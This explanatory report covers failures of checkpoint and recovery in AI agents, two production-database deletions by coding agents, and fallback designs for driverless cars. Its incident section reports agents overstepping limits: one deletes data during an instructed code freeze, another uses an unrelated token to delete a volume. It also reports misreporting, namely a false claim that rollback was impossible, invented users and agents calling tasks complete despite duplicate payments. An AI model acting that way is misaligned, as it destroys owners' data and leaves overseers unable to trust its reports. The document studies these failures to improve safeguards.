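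They then had one model, gpt-oss-20b, give each operation an identifier, and their software returned the stored result whenever an identifier was repeated. This made no clear difference in 17 test cases. Six recoveries did harm without identifiers, five did with them, and seven did when the software also rejected calls that lacked one. The model kept giving the same operation a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also cite an experiment with deliberate crashes in which agents generated new identifiers in 29 of 66 recoveries.

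Keys worked much better in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services that lost replies or delayed requests. When every write accepted a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Li's agents still had the first request, including any key, in context when they retried. An agent restored to a point before that request has no key to copy, however good the model is.

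The agent could instead check the bank's records before paying again. In Li's tests, the best models duplicated a payment or other write in 0.5% of runs when the records could show whether the first request had gone through, but in 56% when that request was still on its way. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose an agent would resend a lost request within time T, and a completed payment takes time λ to appear in the records. If the original request takes longer than T + λ to go through, the agent sees the same thing it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it resends. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Users also cannot rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, because it reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

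### States from different moments

The double payment is one case of a more general problem described by Wu and colleagues, whose comparison of checkpoint tools appeared earlier. In slightly simplified notation, a rollback produces the combined state

X = (s_K, ρ, W_r)

K is the set of components the checkpoint covers, and s_K is their saved state. The components outside K have state ρ, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint. W_r is the outside world at the time of the rollback. In Bob's case, s_K is the context from before the transfer, while W_r includes a bank account that has already received the money.

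Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. A run has it when the states, decisions, assumptions and effects that carry over a rollback fit together as they would in one valid, uninterrupted run. The five kinds of failure they looked for in that comparison are five ways to lose it. The table gives the totals for all 1,735 runs, with hypothetical examples of an agent paying a company's invoices from a list.

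| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits internal state | The context records that the agent checked the list, but the list was outside the checkpoint and comes back as an older, unchecked version | 1,166 (67%) |
| The saved parts are out of step | The checkpoint holds the context from after a correction and the list from before it | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed | The context contains a supplier's bank details, which the supplier has since changed | 198 (11%) |
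| A rerun gives a different result | A random sample of invoices revealed an error before the crash, but a new sample reveals none, so the agent pays | 1,174 (68%) |
| The agent loses the record of an external effect | The agent paid after the checkpoint, and the restored context shows the invoice as unpaid | 40 (2%) |

The figures count mismatches that could affect a task, not actual harm. The last row probably understates the risk for agents that handle payments, because few test tasks involved outside services.

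Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted before recording, which risks repeating the action. It went wrong in 93 when the agent recorded first, which risks skipping an action that never happened.

Saving more in each checkpoint doesn't solve this problem either. Even with E2B's whole-machine snapshots, the outside world had changed in a way that mattered in 55 of 347 runs. Making saved notes more exact is a partial remedy. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions such as "now" and "current state" whose meaning can change after a rollback, and they recommend recording the actual time or version instead.

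### Approvals that become usable again

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. If the agent deletes the data and the harness then restores a checkpoint from just after the approval, the agent holds the token again and has no record of using it.

The service that receives the token determines whether it works a second time. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again both times, while one that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. That list must be stored outside anything an operator might roll back. A user of Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, reported that a single-use token reappeared when the database was restored from a snapshot.

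### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log that survives the restore. Their system, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call, with its details and result. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect what the agent intended, such as the amount and the recipient.

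If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and sends nothing to the bank. This replay would leave Bob with $500. If the purpose differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch (a fork). It also warns an agent that is about to reuse an approval. However, Zheng and colleagues had not implemented ACRFence when they published the design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

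It can be hard to tell whether two requests are for the same payment. If a user owes Bob $500 twice, the second transfer has the same amount and recipient as the first. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that software comparing only the content of calls would have recognized every harmful call in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have matched calls that the task required, such as putting a product back in the basket after emptying it.

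*Mnemosyne* (2026) identifies a payment by the obligation it settles, such as the deposit for a particular hotel booking. In its example, an agent proposes to pay the same deposit again under a new key, and the system rejects the payment or holds it for review. Two separate debts to the same person would have separate entries. This requires the system to have a record of what each payment is for before the money moves.

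The log can also be incomplete if a crash comes after the bank pays but before the payment is logged. *Nexus* (2026) tested this with an agent that crashed just after the third stage of a six-stage task took effect. Without a log, six runs repeated a total of 18 stages. Every run still produced the right final output, so checking the output would have missed the duplicates. With a guarded log, the software paused at the stage whose result was unknown and continued only when a caller explicitly accepted the risk of a retry.

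The software in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reduces the uncertainty by recording each action before sending it and checking its status with the service after a failure. An idempotency key alone would prevent a second payment but would not show whether the first had gone through. If the service supports neither keys nor status checks, the software must either stop or risk a duplicate.

### A contract for resuming

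Frameworks can repeat completed work even when no model rewrites the request. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks with fixed programs in place of language models, and counted external effects in a separate record. The tests measured the frameworks against a contract with six requirements:

- Recovery continues from the last saved state.
- Each external effect happens at most once on a branch.
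- A new answer at an earlier decision point leads to the outcome for that answer.
- The framework refuses to save a state that breaks the program's own format rules.
- One approval releases an action only once.
- The same saved state always leads to the same decision about what to run again.

The requirements on new answers and on approvals can conflict when a "yes" to the same question arrives twice. The framework should ignore the second "yes" if the network delivered one message twice, but should run the action again if the user wants a second branch with the same answer. Khan proves that no framework can always respond correctly unless the message is marked as a retry or a fork, because the two are otherwise identical.

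No two of the frameworks behaved alike:

| Framework | What happened after a crash or restore |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It ran a completed task again, although it had saved the result |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It ran completed steps again, although its documentation said it would not |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | It repeated work that came before a pause in the same step, as its documentation warns |
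| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | It repeated no effects |

In one CrewAI test, the program's counter finished at the correct value, 11, because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the beginning. But a separate record showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice even though the program's state looked right.

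LangGraph also mishandled human approvals. When a person went back to an approval and changed the answer from yes to no, LangGraph still used the original yes in all 80 runs with two Claude models. When two processes resumed the same paused run at once, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials on each of two databases.

These results describe releases from July 2026, when only some of the problems appeared to have been fixed. Users had reported two bugs in LangGraph's 1.1 releases that repeated work after a pause, but Khan found neither in version 1.2.9. All five LangGraph releases tested, starting with 1.0.5, ignored a changed answer. CrewAI's behaviour contradicted its documentation in every tested release that had the feature. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removed the functions for saving and resuming. In August, Wu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems and found no general mechanism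 that tied checkpoints to external effects.

Khan also released REMIT, an add-on that makes LangGraph use the changed answer. An optional setting handles simultaneous resumes by having each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts. Only one claim can succeed, and with this setting the action ran once in all ten trials on each database. Developers have to switch it on because LangGraph reads a paused run the same way whether it is resuming the run or only displaying it, and without an extra label, displaying the run would use up the approval.

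Another option is a durable-execution engine, which saves the result of each step and reuses it after a crash. One such engine, DBOS, passed every test Khan gave it but took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval. In the crash test, the crash came after DBOS had saved the step's result. The program still has to supply an idempotency key to guard against a crash between an outside payment and that save.

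### Checking a restore before it takes effect

A log is a check on one call at a time, but a restore can also leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for this in advance. In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier and tries to merge the two branches. A careless restore could lead the agent to ask for approval twice or pay both suppliers.

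To judge such a change, the checker needs a record that the agent cannot alter, with four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the results it must still be able to reach;
- which calls refer to the same action;
- what the system has already authorized and how far each call has got;
- which rules apply to a call that is under way when the change happens.

Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that all four are necessary. If any one is missing, the checker cannot distinguish between two situations that require different answers. For Bob's transfer, the record would show that the restored call and the original refer to the same payment, so the restored call would reuse the existing authorization and would not send the bank a second request.

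The checker lists every order of calls that finishes the task within the rules. It then removes any order that could, partway through, make a required result impossible, and repeats this until no more need removing. Suppose a software team must keep two kinds of release possible. A normal release needs approval and then deployment, while an emergency release needs deployment and then a report. The rules forbid approval after deployment. If deployment comes first, the normal release can no longer finish, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency release then has no permitted order left, so the checker removes the normal order too and rejects the change, even though each release was safe on its own.

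If some orders remain, they form the largest safe set, and the surrounding software enforces them on every later call. The researchers proved the core of the method in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The core covers all six forms of fork, restore and merge in the paper. The checker passed 19 tests and accepted changes to tasks with up to 128 possible results in less than 54 milliseconds. But the number of possible orders can grow quickly. Six calls that can happen in any order have 720, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

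The guarantee also depends on conditions that many agents do not meet. Every tool call must pass through the trusted software, and the outside service must recognize repeated requests or be able to report whether an action happened. The software must also have a finite, registered description of the calls the task can make, including which ones count as the same action. It rejects any call outside that description, so an agent that needs another tool must wait for an authorized person or program to register it.

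## Two production databases deleted by coding agents

A safety check on an agent works only if the agent cannot bypass it. In two widely reported incidents, no such check protected a company's production database, the live database its customers rely on. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted data belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms.

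### Replit and the SaaStr database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context. SaaStr says that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and that a real freeze was impossible on Replit at the time.

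The agent needed no special credential to reach the live data because Replit gave the app a single database for both development and real use. Around 17 July, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin ran the rollback himself, and it worked. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he announced both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July, so the data was probably missing for about a day at most.

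According to Replit's guide at the time, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reversed "any database changes", contrary to what the agent had said. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. SaaStr believes the false answer nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged it if he had known then what he knows now.

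Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Lemkin credits himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both can be right, since Lemkin started the rollback using a feature Replit had built and earlier versions it had kept.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

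The agent found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the production database. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

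The volume's backups were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from emails, calendars and Stripe payments.

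The old backup did not match Stripe's records. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the last three months no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still charging them because the restore did not extend to Stripe. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. By then the rental firms had been working from the three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab does not explain how anyone combined their new entries with the recovered data.

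### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. At PocketOS, one token could delete the database and its ordinary backups in one request, so keeping more backups on the same volume would not have helped.

Railway had already warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had also raised the problem before the incident in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping the production one by mistake and losing its backups too.

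Abdelwahab's account of the backups differs from Crane's. He writes that the deletion only made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. He does not say whether the recovered data came from the backups or the off-site copies. Either way, the data survived the agent's request, but Crane needed Railway's staff to restore it.

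The agent at SaaStr claimed to have destroyed every earlier version, but the rollback worked, so at least one had survived. Replit's saved history was therefore a more independent backup than the copies on PocketOS's volume, although each depended on the company that hosted the live data.

Since the incident, Railway has stated more explicitly in its documentation that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data. It advises customers who want protection against losing the volume to make logical dumps, which export a database's contents to a file. A customer can keep that file with another provider, under a different password. But if the password is on the computer where the agent works, the agent may find it, as it found PocketOS's token. Checking that backups are independent therefore has to cover every credential an agent could find, as well as those its owner meant to give it.

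### Confessions and other unreliable reports

After each deletion, the agent wrote an apology that some reports treated as a confession. A language model generates such an explanation from its context and the question it was just asked, so it can be wrong about what happened and why. Lemkin's question already contained much of the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it said yes.

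The agent's fuller explanation, quoted by 80 Level, doesn't quite make sense. The agent wrote that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, then ran a command that updates the database's structure to match the app's code. But if the database was already empty, that command did not empty it. The agent also wrote that the software had detected no changes to make. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but the explanation of how came from the agent.

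The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every principle it had been given. One of the rules it quoted prohibits destructive Git commands. The agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API, so that rule, read literally, did not apply. The deletion request is better evidence than the agent's confession, which Crane presents as important, because he reproduces the request in his post and Railway confirms receiving it.

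Operators should likewise use something other than the agent to check whether the data can be recovered, such as the provider's list of saved versions or a trial restore into a separate database. A dashboard can also be wrong, as Railway's apparently was when it showed the backups as unavailable. The restored records need checking too, because plausible names don't prove that the original data is back. LatestLY reports that Replit's agent had invented 4,000 users.

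### Human repair and the changes that followed

People repaired the damage in both cases. Lemkin ran the rollback, Crane rebuilt bookings by hand, and Railway's staff recovered the missing data. The agents had no equivalent of the undo agents in cloud operations. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gives no measurements, but the false answer about rollback is one example of an agent making recovery harder.

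Replit responded by separating development data from production data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read a separate copy of the production data. This would have blocked the direct deletion at SaaStr. Changes to the database's structure still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. But if the agent renames a column and the user approves the change without confirming that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in that column.

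Replit also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss an app with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but pointed out that it would not truly enforce a code freeze.

Railway's main change was to apply its 48-hour deletion delay to the older route that the agent's request had used. The delay already covered volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab shows how the software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume for deletion then, instead of deleting it at once. The older route had skipped this step. Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

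A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a company that lost its database on a Friday afternoon and did not look until Monday would miss a 48-hour deadline. The delay also may not cover every kind of data loss. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create reported accidentally replacing a production volume (*Production Data Loss*, 2026). The reply on Railway's forum said that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume, but apparently not to one the customer has wiped.

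Crane writes that every Railway token had full access to the account, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He adds that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice clear, and Railway promised to review it. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane also wants limits on what it can do. A token for managing production domains would still need access to production, so a limit by environment alone might not have saved the database.

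Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to share, and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Crane also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. Abdelwahab's list of changes to the API does not include one. When Tom's Hardware reported on the recovery, it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

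Another approach is to let agents work on copies. In the Latent Space interview *Railway* (2026), Railway's chief executive Jake Cooper predicted that repair agents working on production without a safe way to copy volumes would eventually destroy a database. He wants them to test changes on a copy that closely matches production, with personal data altered. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced the general release of isolated virtual machines for coding agents, which users can checkpoint and duplicate. Users can also connect these machines to their existing databases, but restoring a checkpoint of the machine's files would not reverse an agent's changes to a connected database.

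### What checkpoints in coding tools restore

Many coding tools have a rewind or rollback button, but it may not cover the most damaging actions. Research on agent checkpoints sorts tools by recovery boundary, the limit of what they can restore, and the tools' own documentation shows that this boundary can be narrow. The table compares Replit, Anthropic's Claude Code and CodeBuddy Code, a similar tool described in CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*.

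| Tool | What a rollback can restore | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Project files, the development database and the agent's memory | The production database |
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools | Files changed by shell commands |
| CodeBuddy Code | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Files changed by shell commands, including deleted or moved files |

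A coding agent can change a file either with an editing tool or with a shell command. A call to an editing tool specifies the file, so the harness can save the old version first. A shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system, may start a program that changes thousands of files without giving the harness a list of them. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the three tools whose changes are tracked: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit.

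This leaves out the commands that can delete the most at once. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it used a shell command, the usual way to delete so many files, Claude Code's rewind could not have restored them. The PocketOS agent used a shell command to delete a disk on another company's servers. Even a perfect checkpoint of the agent's workspace would not have covered that disk.

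Replit has changed what a rollback restores more than once. When Lemkin used the rollback in 2025, it restored the only database his app had. In the May 2026 version of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback left the development database unchanged unless the user selected it. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback restores the development database along with the files but never changes production data. Separating the two databases protects live data from the agent, but it also means that the rollback Lemkin used to recover his data would not recover it today.

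Replit now has a separate recovery system for production data. It keeps a continuous history, by default for seven days, and a user can restore the database to any second in that period. Some plans allow 28 days, but a user can also shorten the period to six hours or turn the history off. After a restore, the user can go further back but not forward again, so choosing the wrong moment can cause a second loss. For most databases, the user can open a read-only view of the data at the chosen moment before restoring, to check that the missing records are there.

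The production database and the app's code have to be restored separately. If the agent has also changed the code, the restored database may lack a column that the new code needs. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

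## Driverless cars that stop when they are unsure

A driverless car cannot roll back its actions as a database can, so designers give it a safe state to retreat to, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. In this state, the car is usually parked away from traffic with its hazard lights on.

How far the car can drive to reach a safe stopping place depends on how much of it still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults in five levels, which it disclosed in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). The filing contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

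| Level | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
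| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its own lane |

Stopping in the lane is the last resort because other drivers may hit a stationary car. After a collision, Cruise's software either made an emergency stop or pulled the car over to the outermost lane, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how serious it seemed.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car travelling at about 19 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent used the Cruise car's recorded data to reconstruct what the car did next. The times below count from when the Cruise car touched her.

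| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It detects that something is in the way, and begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
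| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software got the location of the impact wrong. It worked out the location from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before contact. The car's lidar, a laser scanner, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision, for which the prescribed response was to pull over.

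A second error made the first one worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The recovery procedure caused the dragging, and a car that could only brake and stay put would have done her less harm. A much cruder check, on whether the wheels were turning together, ended the movement. The software never identified a person under the car.

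After a collision, a driverless car should need stronger evidence to move than to stay still, because pulling over could kill a person underneath it, while staying still unnecessarily blocks a lane until someone moves the car. If the car lost track of an object just before the impact, that is a reason to distrust the car's diagnosis of what happened.

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software, but does not explain how the new version distinguishes a person under the bumper from a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could have contributed to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles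 a day, that would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, sometimes over a bad connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

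### When a fallback should take over

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for handing control to a fallback. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running. It has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and may be a neural network whose safety nobody can prove. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can verify is safe. A monitor switches control between them. The monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

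The fallback can do a different job from the main controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. For example, a car's main controller might take passengers across a city, while its fallback can only brake.

The monitor must switch while the fallback can still succeed. The states from which the fallback can bring the system back under control are called its region of attraction. For a car braking in front of an obstacle, the boundary is easy to calculate. At speed v, with braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

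v² / (2a)

to stop. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. Suppose the obstacle is 10.5 metres away and the monitor checks ten times a second. The car can still stop in time, but by the next check it will have travelled another metre, and 9.5 metres is too short. The monitor has to switch now, even though the main controller has not yet made a mistake that anyone could see.

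This guarantee depends on the monitor having accurate information about the car and the road. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 25 metres to stop, so a monitor set for a dry road would switch far too late. Cruise does not describe its software as a Simplex system, but its collision response failed in a similar way. The car could have stayed still, but the software moved it because it had the wrong position for the pedestrian.

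### Recovery RL

To prove where a fallback works, engineers need a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. They rarely have one for a robot that handles objects it sees through a camera. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) had such a robot learn from experience both the fallback and where it works.

Their robot has two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The task policy learns to complete the task and ignores safety. The recovery policy learns to reduce risk. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the risk of taking action a in state s:

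Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot is already in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. E is the average over possible next states s′ and actions a′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to dangers further in the future. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries out the action if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

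One of the test tasks was to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. Take illustrative values of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, and suppose the task policy proposes a straight pull. There is a 30% chance that a block topples, which has a risk of 1, and a 70% chance of reaching a state where the remaining risk is 0.1. The estimate is

0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.333

This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the recovery policy takes over. It might nudge the red block away from its neighbours, with a 2% chance of toppling one and a 98% chance of reaching a state with a risk of 0.05. This action has a risk of about 0.06. Once the red block has more room, the risk of the same pull may fall below the threshold, which would let the task policy continue.

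The rule checks only the task policy's proposal, so the robot would carry out whatever the recovery policy chose even if every available action were dangerous. The discount also limits how far ahead the critic can warn of a violation. With these values, an unavoidable violation 15 steps away has a risk of 0.206 and triggers a switch, but one 16 steps away has a risk of 0.185 and does not.

When the recovery policy steps in during training, the robot never carries out the unsafe action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore recorded the outcome of the recovery action as if the proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns what happens when it proposes a straight pull. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task.

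The safety critic and the recovery policy also need examples of failure before the robot starts to learn the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers deliberately steered the robot towards obstacles. For the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks, and measured the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In a test on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was three times as high, though they ran each method only three times. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's surroundings did much better than one that did not.

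In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this encouraging, because a robot that can detect danger could call a human supervisor instead. They offered no formal guarantee of safety.

### Newer fallback designs

Recent work keeps the main controller and the fallback separate, but has the monitor account for current conditions. A region of attraction calculated in advance for all conditions has to be conservative, so the monitor often switches to the fallback earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot that has several verified fallbacks and calculates the safe region for current conditions as it drives.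 This gives the main controller more room to operate and lets the robot switch to the fallback that recovers best. The system kept the robot safe both when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception, where Cruise's error began. The Simplex approach combines different algorithms or sensors because two copies of the same learned component are likely to miss the same things. In this version, the learned and safety components also exchange information about what they detect.

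A car can avoid every collision and still end up somewhere it cannot continue from. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks each high-level command before the car carries it out, to confirm that the car will still be able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its budget. The check covers only the vehicle's own mission, not the effect on a city when hundreds of vehicles fall back at once.

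### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis ask a person for help when they are unsure. A car treats a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told its regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and the remote workers fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. An earlier company account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), explained that Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals on the day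 of the power cut.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The count includes cars held up by traffic, not only those stopped at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops rather than cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's percentage.

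A small increase in requests can create a long queue. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask remote workers for help at one in four of them. That makes 40 requests a minute, the most the workers can answer. If the cars ask at half the signals, the queue grows until 400 cars are waiting and only the other 400 are making new requests. Each car then waits ten minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

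According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

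Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is less clear if the remote workers are part of the fallback. A car that waits for confirmation is safe only if someone answers soon, and the software kept sending requests to a team that could not keep up.

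Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in that area then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This removes much of the queue for remote help, but one wrong label could affect every car in the area.

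Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply, so cars might lose contact with their remote workers when they most need help.

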